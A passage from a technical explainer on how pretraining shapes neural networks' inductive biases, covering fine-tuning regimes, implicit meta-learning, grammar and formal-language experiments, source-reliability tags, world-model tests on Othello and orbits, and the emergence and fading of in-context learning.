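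The bias from pretraining is equally strong whether or not it suits the new task, because the formula for k depends only on the starting weights and the result of pretraining. Anguita and colleagues measure error by the squared distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Pretraining on feature 1 cuts this error from 0.5 to less than 0.001 if the new task depends on feature 1, but raises it to 1.92 if the task depends on feature 2. When the new task always depends on one of these two features, pretraining on feature 1 reduces the average error only if feature 1 is the right one at least 74% of the time.

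The strength of the bias depends on the starting weights. With c = 1 instead of 0.01, the same pretraining on feature 1 leads to weights of only 0.55 and 0.45, because the growth during pretraining is small compared with the starting weights.

### Four regimes of fine-tuning

Anguita and colleagues describe fine-tuning by how strongly it favours the features that pretraining used and by whether it favours solutions that use few features, which they treat as the mark of rich learning. Extreme starting weights produce three limiting regimes, and a fourth lies between them.

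| Regime | What fine-tuning prefers | Weights that produce it | Task on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Rich, independent of pretraining | Few features, old or new | λ near −1, γ near 0 | Uses none of the old features |
| II. Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Old features, with the weight spread among them | c near 0, λ near 1 | Uses exactly the old features |
| III. Lazy, independent of pretraining | Weight spread over all features | Very large c or γ | None of the three tasks |
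| IV. Rich, dependent on pretraining | Few features, mostly old ones | Intermediate values | Uses some of the old features |

Anguita and colleagues prove that the more a network relies on pretrained features, the less it can favour solutions with few features, so no choice of weights gives the strongest form of both preferences. A lazy stage can also have an acquired bias, as in Regime II, where the kernel already favours the old features when fine-tuning begins and hardly changes afterwards.

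In this model, λ doesn't affect the function learned in pretraining, but it does affect the function learned in later fine-tuning. Two networks can therefore have the same pretraining data and the same outputs after pretraining, yet have different inductive biases when fine-tuned.

The effect of λ also depends on the amount of pretraining data. When there was too little data to recover the first task, the choice of λ made almost no difference because fine-tuning had little to reuse. With somewhat more data, but still too little to recover the task exactly, a negative λ could help even when both tasks used the same features, because it let fine-tuning correct pretraining errors. The error predictions come from the replica method, a statistical physics technique that is not rigorous in general, but they matched simulations of the network.

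To test whether starting weights have similar effects in ordinary networks, Anguita and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18, a common type of image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in a set of small photographs, then fine-tuned it on the other two. They repeated this with fifty random choices of classes. Fine-tuned networks generalised better when the early layers started with unusually small weights, and worse when all the weights started larger. Shrinking the last layer after pretraining helped at intermediate amounts of data. The benefit of small early weights persisted when they fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers instead, used the Adam optimiser, or divided the classes 60 to 40. But the individual settings did not always rank in the same order, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

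Anguita and colleagues also found that, in the settings that helped, fine-tuning reduced the number of dimensions that the ResNets' last layer used, and nearly all the remaining dimensions were already present after pretraining. The theory predicts this for regime IV, in which fine-tuning selects a subset of the features learned in pretraining.

In another experiment, a small Transformer, the architecture behind language models, was trained on arithmetic that wraps round at a fixed number (the modulus). It was pretrained on addition and multiplication with moduli of 33, 145 and 194, then fine-tuned with nine moduli, some of them new. Smaller starting weights in the first layer generally reduced the error. Moduli that shared no prime factor with the old ones were noticeably harder for the network, as one would expect if it were reusing features tied to the old moduli's prime factors.

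The evidence from these larger networks is less direct than the theorem. Anguita and colleagues did not control how many features the tasks shared or compare networks with identical outputs. Their experiments show that the starting weights affect how well fine-tuning generalises, roughly as the theory predicts, but they don't separate an acquired bias from the content that came with it.

### Whether training favours the bias

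In the two-feature example, feature 1's weights grew during pretraining because larger weights gave better outputs. The same weights later made feature 1 easy to use, so this bias was a by-product of learning the content.

Training could still favour some biases indirectly, because it takes many steps and each one starts where the last ended. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman analysed this effect in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018). Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of the loss on two batches of examples at the starting parameters. Let H₁ and H₂ be the tables of second derivatives, which describe how each gradient changes as the parameters move.

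A step on batch 1 moves the parameters by −ηg₁. At the new position, the gradient for batch 2 is about g₂ − ηH₂g₁, so the two steps together move the parameters by

−η(g₁ + g₂) + η²H₂g₁

If batch 2 comes first, the last term is η²H₁g₂ instead. Over many random orders, the average movement is

−η(g₁ + g₂) + (η²/2)(H₂g₁ + H₁g₂)

The first part reduces the loss on both batches. The last bracket is, by the product rule, the gradient of the inner product g₁·g₂, which is the sum of the products of the two gradients' entries for each parameter. The second part therefore moves the parameters in the direction that raises g₁·g₂ fastest.

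A step on batch 1 reduces the loss on batch 2 by about η g₁·g₂, so a larger inner product means that learning from one batch helps more with the other. If each batch is a single example, the inner product is e(x₁) × e(x₂) × K(x₁, x₂). Suppose a network prices two houses too low. Both error signals are negative, so the extra term tends to raise the kernel value between them, and a correction to one then carries over more to the other. If one price is too low and the other too high, the term tends to reduce the kernel value. Training can therefore favour kernel changes that make later steps more useful, even though the loss contains no reward for learning quickly.

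### Asking for fast learning outright

Meta-learning aims to train a network to learn new tasks well. The best-known meta-learning method for neural networks is MAML, which Finn and colleagues proposed in 2017. MAML looks for starting parameters from which a few steps of training on some examples of a task give a low loss on other examples of the same task. It improves these parameters by differentiating through the training steps to calculate how each starting parameter affects that loss.

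Nichol and colleagues introduced a simpler method called Reptile. It trains on one task for several steps, moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the result, then repeats this with other tasks. With only one step per task, Reptile would be ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, but further steps introduce the inner-product term. MAML has the same term, four times as strong relative to the main one. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) notes that Reptile does not directly optimise for fast learning as MAML does, and that it may perform somewhat worse in some settings.

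Nichol and colleagues tested MAML and Reptile on sine waves. Each task was a wave with a random height and shift, and the network had to predict the whole curve from ten points. Because of the random shifts, the waves average out to zero, so a network that minimises its average loss over all tasks learns to output zero everywhere. The starting networks from MAML and Reptile also output roughly zero, but after 32 training steps on ten points they closely matched the new wave. Reptile's network also inferred values well away from those points.

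Like the reset networks in the two-feature example, these networks output about zero but have a strong inductive bias for later learning. MAML selected this bias because it led to good learning on the training tasks, whereas pretraining on feature 1 produced the reset networks' bias without comparing how different networks would learn.

### How much ordinary training can favour a bias

The inner-product term exists in ordinary training too, but it is small. Halving the step size halves the main movement per step and quarters the movement from the inner-product term, so over a whole run with twice as many steps, the term contributes about half as much. Its effect grows when summed over more consecutive steps, but Nichol and colleagues warn that their approximation holds only while the step size times the number of steps is small. We can therefore infer little from it about a long training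 run as a whole.

Whether the inner-product term counts as a preference for alignment also depends on what the two steps are compared with. The term is absent from a single step on both batches at once, so in that comparison it is an addition. Perfectly smooth descent on the combined loss also contains the term, so it cancels when the two steps are compared with that instead. The remaining difference is −(η²/4) times the gradient of |g₁|² + |g₂|², which pushes towards small gradients on each batch.

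This agrees with a 2021 result by Smith and colleagues, which *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) cites. They showed that stochastic gradient descent penalises differences between the gradients of different batches, more strongly when the batches are smaller. A network can reduce these differences by aligning its gradients or just by making them smaller, and smaller gradients alone would not make it learn better.

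Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that language models learned more from new statements marked like earlier reliable ones, and tested whether gradient alignment could explain this. Before the model trained on the new statements, they compared each statement's gradient with the gradients for questions about it. The two were more closely aligned when the statement had the reliable marker. The effect also weakened as the batches grew, and practically disappeared when each step used all the data. But the models' performance on everything else also declined with larger batches, so this doesn't establish the cause. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that alignment is probably part of the mechanism, but that it is unclear whether the bias of stochastic gradient descent produces it.

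Even if it does, both gradients in the inner product come from training batches, so the term can favour only updates that help on the training distribution. Reptile draws successive batches from one task, so the term favours learning that carries over within that task. Ordinary training mixes all its data, so the term favours whatever carries over between random batches. In the experiments with coloured digits, a network that learned to use the patch on one batch would usually do better on the next, so the gradients would align through the patch as well as the digit's shape. This alignment would reinforce the network's reliance on the patch, which causes errors when the patch becomes misleading.

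## Experiments on language, source reliability and physics

In the coloured-digit experiments, the training data fitted two rules, one about the patch and one about the shape, and only the test images showed which rule a network had learned. Researchers use similarly ambiguous data to study how pretraining changes a language model's biases. They fine-tune the model on examples that fit two rules equally well, then test it on cases where the rules give different answers.

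### Ambiguous grammar lessons

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built twenty tasks of this kind. In each, a model sorts sentences into two classes, and the training labels fit both a linguistic rule and a surface rule. In one task, every sentence in the first class has a main verb ending in *-ing* and also contains the word *the*, while sentences in the second class have neither. Each test sentence has only one of the two features. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, and −1 means it always follows the surface rule.

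The test makes sense only if the model can detect both features. Warstadt and colleagues therefore ran nine control tasks, one for each feature, in which the labels depended on that feature alone. They discarded results for any feature on which a model scored below 0.7. Most models passed, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did badly at recognising adjectives and one grammatical construction.

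The models were versions of RoBERTa, a Transformer that learns by filling in missing words. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve of them, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public version, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. To measure the strength of a model's preference, they replaced a few of the 10,000 training examples with ones that fit only the linguistic rule. A model that adopts the linguistic rule with fewer of these examples has a stronger linguistic bias.

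| Words of pretraining text | Clarifying examples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | Switch still incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion | None in some cases |

The models could detect linguistic features long before they tended to use them. A model pretrained on 10 million words could already pick out main verbs ending in *-ing*, but it usually relied on the word *the* when that predicted the labels equally well. Only the public RoBERTa usually relied on the verb without examples showing which feature determined the labels.

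The preference also depended on the surface cue. Most models ignored sentence length even without clarifying examples, but they relied much more on capitalised titles than on grammar. The public model was also trained on more kinds of text than the others, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference. Passing a control task shows that a model can learn a feature, but not how easily. Pretraining made one feature easier to use than the other in the two-feature network of the previous section, and it may have had a similar effect here.

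Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, tested models that rewrite sentences. To turn an English statement into a yes-or-no question, a speaker moves the main auxiliary verb to the front. In *The dog has eaten*, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so the example fits a rule about grammar and a rule about position. *The dog that hasn't barked has eaten* separates the two rules. The correct question is *Has the dog that hasn't barked eaten?*, but a model that moves the first auxiliary produces *Hasn't the dog that barked has eaten?*

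The models trained on 100,000 examples. In about half, the correct output was just a copy of the sentence, and the rest fitted both rules. A second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, had the same design. The table shows how often each model moved the correct word in English sentences for which the two rules give different answers.

| Model | Pretraining | Questions | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|
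| LSTM (an older type of network) | None | 11% | 5% |
| Small Transformer | None | 7% | 4% |
| T5 | English | 87% | 100% |
| BART | English | 96% | 100% |
| mT5 | Many languages | 99% | 100% |
| mBART | Many languages | 59% | 80% |

All six models were at least 95% accurate on new sentences of the kind they had trained on. When the models without pretraining failed on other kinds of sentence, they had nearly always followed the positional rule. Mueller and colleagues also randomised the weights of the pretrained models and trained these versions on the same tasks. These versions also relied mainly on position, so the architecture doesn't explain the difference between the models with and without pretraining.

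However, pretraining may have taught these models the answer. English text is full of questions, so a model trained on enough of it may already have learned how to form them. Mueller and colleagues used odd sentences about yaks and unicorns so that the models could not rely on familiar phrases, but the rule itself is still part of English. Their results show that pretraining changed how the models generalised from ambiguous examples, but not that the models would also favour a grammatical rule in a language absent from their training data.

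### Brackets before English

Using an artificial language can keep English out of the earlier training. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models first on strings of symbols and then on English. They cite similar earlier work, including McCoy and Griffiths (2023), who distilled a chosen prior into a network by training it on formal languages.

Hu and colleagues compared four such languages.

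| Language | Example | Rule | Effect on later English loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | One type of bracket, properly nested | Helped |
| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | 64 types of bracket, properly nested | Second best |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | 64 types, all closed, but pairs may cross | Best |
| ww | 123123 | A string followed by its copy | No help |

The main experiments used a model with 160 million parameters. It trained for 500 to 4,000 steps on one of the languages, then for 10,000 steps on about 665 million tokens of web text. Other models skipped the first stage, or spent 500 steps on random strings or additional web text. Random strings made the later loss worse. Five hundred steps on k-Shuffle Dyck reduced that loss more than 500 steps on additional web text. A model with a billion parameters needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same loss on English when it trained on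 k-Shuffle Dyck first.

None of these models had been trained on any English before the web text, except those given some web text earlier, so the bracket strings must have changed how the models learned English. All four artificial languages also made the models better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even ww, which didn't reduce the loss. Additional web text did not produce this improvement.

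To trace the effect inside the network, Hu and colleagues found a small set of attention heads (the parts of a Transformer that move information between positions in a text) that could handle the brackets. After the network had learned English, they kept only these heads and compared it with versions that kept the same number of randomly chosen heads. The heads from the bracket stage remained important for grammar.

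The bracket stage did not reward a model for learning English well, so the helpful bias was a by-product. Training for too long on the bracket languages that helped made the later English loss worse again. The best length was about 500 steps for k-Shuffle Dyck and 1,000 for k-Dyck.

Hu and colleagues had predicted that a language would help if it had nested or crossing dependencies, as English does, and if Transformers could learn it in a way that extends to longer strings. They judged the second condition by whether C-RASP, a simple programming language for describing what Transformers can compute, can express the language's rule. The best performer, k-Shuffle Dyck, meets both conditions, and ww meets neither in full. But 1-Dyck also meets both and did worse than k-Dyck, which C-RASP cannot express. 1-Dyck may have done worse because it has only two symbols, while the others have 128. Still,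 the ranking only partly supports the prediction.

### Learning which source to believe

Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied a bias that depends on a label attached to each statement. They used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions about each person. They replaced most of the names with meaningless aliases. If Cleopatra's alias is *xyz*, for example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" is "Queen".

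In the first stage of fine-tuning, the model trained on these questions and answers together with separate definitions of the aliases. Each definition consisted of a tag, an alias and a person's name. The tag was one of two random six-character strings. Definitions with one tag always named the right person, while those with the other always named someone whose life did not fit the answers. The model could therefore use the reliable definitions to predict answers, but the unreliable ones were misleading.

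The second stage introduced new aliases for other people. It contained only definitions, all of them correct, whichever tag they had. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately when their definitions had the tag that had been reliable in the first stage. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later training.

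The design separates bias from content well. The model had no information about the new aliases before the second stage, and both kinds of definition were equally true. The tags were random, and the researchers repeated the experiment twenty times with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people. The differences were small but statistically significant. The model used definitions with the unreliable tag less when it answered questions. It had not simply failed to memorise them, because it fitted both kinds almost equally well during training.

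The model may have learned that the tags mean roughly "this is true" and "this is false". That would be learned content, but it would also produce an acquired bias, because it changes what the model concludes from new definitions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this interpretation useful but doubt that anyone could have predicted the result from it, since the loss in neither stage rewarded the model for applying those meanings to new aliases. They also trained a model on the second stage alone, with the words "is" and "is not" in place of the tags. It learned more from the "is" statements when asked directly who an alias was, but not when asked about facts such as the person's country.

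Some definitions in the second stage had a third tag that was new to the model. When the researchers asked directly for the person's name, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag, a result that remains unexplained. If the new tag is a neutral baseline, the model had learned to discount the unreliable tag heavily and the reliable one slightly, rather than to trust a good source. However, when the model trained on the data from both stages at once, it learned more from definitions with the reliable tag than from those with the new one.

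The bias can also lead a model to false conclusions. In another version of the experiment, 95% of the definitions with the reliable tag were right and 95% of those with the unreliable tag were wrong. The model relied more on the reliable tag's false definitions than on the unreliable tag's true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions.

Larger models showed a stronger effect, which first became noticeable at about a billion parameters. This is partly because the task depends on outside knowledge that small models may lack, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in Britain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained a much smaller model from scratch on a version of the task about lists of numbers, which needs no outside knowledge, and found a weak effect over fifty runs. They also found the effect in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 and an image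 classifier trained on grids of handwritten digits. The evidence from T5 is less clear, because its accuracy fell during training and it showed no effect in the two-stage version on a second dataset about films and books.

With the direct questions, the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition. This fits the "reversal curse", the finding that language models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

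Tests of gradient alignment gave mixed results. The gradients for a new definition and its questions were better aligned when the definition had the reliable tag. But the distance between the two gradients was no smaller, and may even have been larger, because the gradients for these definitions were larger. The bias of stochastic gradient descent would more naturally lead to smaller distances. The distances were smaller for the reliable tag on the definitions from the first stage.

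Another possible explanation is that the model learned in the first stage to retrieve information from where it stored reliable definitions, and new definitions with the same tag may be stored there too. To test a simple version of this idea, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried to predict the tag on an alias's definition from the model's internal activity while it answered a question about that alias. They could not do so with definitions in the standard order. The model is therefore unlikely to retrieve the tag and then use it to determine whether to rely on the definition. It might still retrieve information only from where reliable definitions are stored, without representing the tag.

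### Positions on a line and boards in a game

The second-stage definitions were accurate for each alias, so a model that learned more from them learned more true information. Vafa and colleagues asked the harder question of whether a model that predicts sequences well also acquires a bias towards the structure that produced them.

The simplest example is a walker on a line with five positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each symbol in a sequence means a step right, a step left or a pause. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The walker's position is the state, which determines everything that can happen next. A model that has learned to use the state should treat the two sequences alike when it learns something new about either.

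To test this, Vafa and colleagues gave each state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled sequences. They recorded its predictions for new sequences, then repeated the procedure with other random labels, for 100 datasets in all. Two measures summarise the predictions:

respecting state = the chance that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction

distinguishing state = 1 − the chance that two inputs in different states get the same prediction

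Both measures are necessary because a model that always predicts 1 respects state perfectly but never distinguishes one state from another. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

Vafa and colleagues also used Othello, a board game where players take turns placing tiles. The models received only lists of moves, while the state is the full board. After pretraining, each model's top predicted move was legal over 99% of the time. The table compares models pretrained on move sequences to models that started from random weights. Mamba-2 is a newer architecture that reads a sequence step by step.

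| Network | Line: respects state | Line: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

Pretraining changed how the models generalised. In the line task, it mostly moved them towards the true state, although the Transformer improved less than the others. In Othello, it made all five architectures that Vafa and colleagues tested worse at distinguishing boards.

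The Othello models tended to use similar representations for boards that allow the same next moves. The pretrained Transformer scored 0.458 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for boards with different ones, and the other architectures also scored lower when the legal moves were the same. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, the reconstruction often had tiles of the wrong colour or in the wrong place but still allowed exactly the right moves. Pretraining penalised the model only for its predictions of the next move, so two boards with the same legal moves could often share one representation with little increase in the loss.

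Even so, the bias was useful. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three new tasks that depend on the board, such as working out which player has more tiles. Pretrained models did better than randomly initialised ones on all three tasks, in all five architectures. Pretraining raised the Transformer's accuracy on the tile task from 75% to 96%. Models that scored better on the two measures also tended to do better on these tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, though the comparison included only a handful of models.

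### Orbits without Newton

The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet that grows with both masses and shrinks with the square of the distance:

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters to predict positions in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for systems that were not in its training data. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

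They next fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the model's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve the distance. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. The same search on that method's predictions recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

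The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Transformer. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the orbit, so no model could infer it from the positions. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including the true force at two points of each test orbit in the training data. Only the distance changes along an orbit, so a model with the right bias could have inferred the force at the other points from those two. They also tried systems of two bodies with more similar masses, and the formula was wrong again.

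In a smaller test, they gave three of the leading language models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five solar systems and the force at ten points, without saying that these numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor. All three had been trained on a great deal of physics and could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, but they did not use it to extend the unlabelled numbers.

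Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the fault lay in how Vafa and colleagues had set up the model. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols with random starting representations, so the symbols initially carried no information about which places were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues examined the published model, they found it had only partly learned which positions were close together. On a simpler task, predicting points on a wave, they measured how learning of this spatial layout improved with more data and fewer symbols. By their formula, doubling the number of symbols requires about 2.2 times as much data for a model to learn the layout equally well.

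Using the coordinates as numbers avoids this problem, but small errors then build up as the model predicts one position after another. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training. The resulting models predicted orbits more accurately than those that used symbols.

These changes alone did not produce Newton's law. Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions the model could use and tested how well a linear formula could predict various quantities from the model's internal activity, with a score of 1 being perfect.

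| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the model represented the ellipse, as Kepler did. With only two, it represented the force. One can see why from the standard approximation for a moving body. If a is the acceleration and Δt is the time between observations, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a(Δt)²

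A model given only two positions must compute something close to the acceleration, which is proportional to the force, while a model given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue along it. The model with the longer history also made smaller errors, so if training could choose the history length by the loss, it would choose the one that leads to Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues obtained Newton's law by restricting the model to a short history.

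The reply by Liu and colleagues explains much of the original failure, but it doesn't repeat the test by Vafa and colleagues, which measured what a model learned from new data. Liu and colleagues measured what the model represented before it saw any new data. The RoBERTa models represented linguistic features at a stage when they still relied on surface cues instead, so a model that represents the force might not use it in a new task either. Liu and colleagues also gave every sun the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. Fine-tuning their two-position model on a few examples of a new physical quantity would show whether it has acquired a Newtonian bias.

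### How the biases relate to the training loss

Most of these biases reflect distinctions that helped reduce the training loss. Predicting text well depends on grammar, and with enough text the models came to prefer grammatical rules. Predicting the answers about aliases depended on which tag a definition had. Predicting legal moves in Othello required knowing only part of the board, and the models tended to ignore the rest. For orbits, the ellipse gave better predictions than the force when enough past positions were available. Whether a bias matches the world's structure thus depends on whether the training task penalised models that lacked that structure.

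The pattern has exceptions. Training on brackets helped models learn English, even though English played no part in the loss at that stage. The loss also doesn't obviously explain why a model would learn more from a tag it has never seen than from one that had always been reliable.

It is also uncertain whether training favoured any of these biases as ways of learning. A model that represents grammar in order to predict text will probably learn grammatical rules more easily later, just as the two-feature network could more easily learn to use its old feature. The experiment with tags comes closest to showing that training favoured a way of learning. In its first stage, questions and definitions were mixed together over many passes, so a model that learned more from reliable definitions would answer later questions better, and training could have reinforced that way of learning directly. But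 if the model only learned where to look for useful information, the bias would again be a by-product of its learned content.

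## Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so the model cannot be learning from the examples in the prompt by gradient descent on those parameters. It must be using another learning procedure that it acquired in training, somewhat as an animal learns during its life with the genes it was born with.

Learning from examples in the prompt is the clearest case in which training selects a way of learning. How a model learns from its prompt affects its outputs and therefore directly affects the loss, whereas the loss can favour a way of learning from further training only indirectly.

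### Why next-token prediction rewards it

Suppose a short story introduces a smuggler called Ilka Brandt, who appears in no other document. When *Ilka* appears again, a model's memory of other texts wouldn't help it predict *Brandt*. It can predict the word by finding the previous *Ilka* in the story and copying the word that followed, and this procedure works for any other name too. If the training data repeated the same few stories, remembering them would work just as well.

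*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) turned this idea into a test. By its definition, a model can learn a class of functions in context if, for most functions in the class, it can predict the output for a new input from a prompt of input-output pairs. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used such prompts in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* to find out how many tasks a transformer must train on before it can learn new ones.

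Each task is a set of eight hidden weights. An input is a list of eight random numbers, and the output is their weighted sum plus noise. A prompt contains up to sixteen examples of one task, and the model predicts each output from the examples before it. The researchers drew a fixed number of tasks before training and trained the model only on those, with new inputs and noise in every prompt. They then tested it on tasks outside that set.

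### Two ways to read the same prompt

Raventós and colleagues compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The first, which later work calls the memorising predictor, has a list of the training tasks and assumes that the prompt comes from one of them. It gives task i a share of the total weight proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task i would make on the examples in the prompt, and σ² is the variance of the noise. It then predicts with the weighted average of the tasks. No predictor can do better on the training tasks.

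The second predictor is ridge regression, a standard method that fits the examples while keeping the weights small. It is the best predictor when the task could be any draw from the bell curve that produced the training tasks. If a task has only one weight, the slope of a line through zero, ridge regression estimates it as

slope = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose there are only two training tasks, with slopes 1 and −1, and the noise variance is 0.25, as in the experiments. The table shows what each method predicts for x = 3.

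| Examples in the prompt | True answer | Memorising predictor | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), from the training task with slope 1 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.40 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 4), from a new task with slope 2 | 6 | 3.00 | 5.71 |

In the first row, slope 1 fits the example exactly and slope −1 misses it by 2. Slope −1 therefore gets only e⁻⁸, or about 1/3,000, of the weight of slope 1, and the memorising predictor is almost exactly right. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 1/1.25, or 0.8, because a single noisy example is weak evidence that the slope is far from zero.

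In the second row, the squared errors add up to 5 for slope 1 and 45 for slope −1, so the memorising predictor's estimate is again slope 1. More examples could not raise its estimate above 1, because it is a weighted average of 1 and −1. Ridge regression estimates 10/5.25, or about 1.90, and would get closer to 2 with every further example.

Both methods learn from the prompt, but with different inductive biases. The memorising predictor uses the examples only to identify which stored task they come from.

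### The number of tasks at which behaviour changes

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. To find where this change happens, Raventós and colleagues trained on more prompts without adding tasks. Below a threshold that lay between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra prompts brought the model closer to the memorising predictor. Above it, they brought the model closer to ridge regression, even on new tasks.

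At the threshold, the memorising predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the transformer had not simply stored enough tasks to cover every case. At moderate numbers of tasks, the transformer also beat a version of the memorising predictor that blurred each stored task by the best possible amount.

The threshold fell to between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, and roughly doubled when the number of weights per task doubled. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a theory of a simplified transformer in which the change comes when the number of tasks equals the number of weights per task. Here that would be only eight tasks.

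The loss alone can't explain why the transformer came to resemble ridge regression. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, yet above the threshold the model learned a procedure with a higher loss. Raventós and colleagues suspect a built-in bias. In support of this, a penalty on large parameters lowered the threshold, although it also made the model less accurate. Training favours procedures that learn from the prompt because they reduce the loss, but which of these the network learns also depends on its built-in biases.

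The procedure also depends on the distribution of tasks. When the researchers drew the tasks from a distribution with a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve, the transformer learned the best method for that distribution instead of ridge regression.

### Data that favour reading the context

Text isn't divided into regression problems, and a model can often predict it from memory. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied which properties of data produce in-context learning when a model could also rely on memory. They trained transformers on handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each sequence had eight labelled images followed by one for the model to label. Every character kept its label throughout training, so the model could memorise the labels or copy a character's label from earlier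 in the sequence if it had appeared there. To test in-context learning, they used new characters and labelled them 0 or 1 at random.

The models learned more from the context when characters came in clusters, so that the one they had to label had often appeared earlier in the same sequence. They also did when there were more kinds of character, when each had several possible labels, and when the images of a character varied more. These changes either made the context more useful or made the labels harder to memorise. Greater variation in the images made the training task harder, but hindered memorisation more than in-context learning.

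Most models became good at either memorising or in-context learning, but not both. The exceptions were models trained on data in which a few characters were very common and many were rare, with a skew similar to that of words in natural languages. These models memorised the ten most common characters. From the rare characters, which they never memorised, they learned a procedure for learning new characters from the context.

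In-context learning also depended on the architecture. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, did not acquire it from the same data, even with as many parameters as the transformers.

### In-context learning can fade

In-context learning may disappear as training continues. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the character experiment but trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. The models' in-context accuracy rose and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. Copying from the context would have given the right answer on every training sequence, yet the models came to rely on memorised labels.

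Adding more kinds of character or moderately skewing their frequencies slowed the loss of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Deeper networks were not consistently better at keeping this ability. A penalty on large parameters seemed to prevent the loss altogether, but only up to a certain strength.

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) found that in-context learning was replaced by a strategy that relied only partly on memory. The network combined what it had memorised about the characters with the list of labels in the context, ignoring which image each label belonged to. For a time, both strategies operated in the same network.

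The change can also go the other way. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), models trained on characters relied first on the context and later on memory, while models trained to predict points on sine waves did the reverse.

### Why a model memorises or generalises

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both the threshold and the fading by a trade-off between loss and complexity. They trained transformers on linear regression, on a classification task and on guessing the mix of balls in an urn. In each case, the models' behaviour mostly moved between a memorising predictor and a generalising one, which assumes that the task could be any draw from the distribution behind the training tasks. Their formula for the log-odds in favour of the memorising predictor after N training steps is

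γN^(1−α)ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is its extra complexity, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. They obtain the constants α and γ, and a third constant inside ΔK, by fitting the formula to the trained models.

Early in training, N is small, so the complexity term dominates and the simpler, generalising predictor wins. If training continues, the loss term grows until the memorising predictor takes over, which happens at

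N* = (ΔK / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

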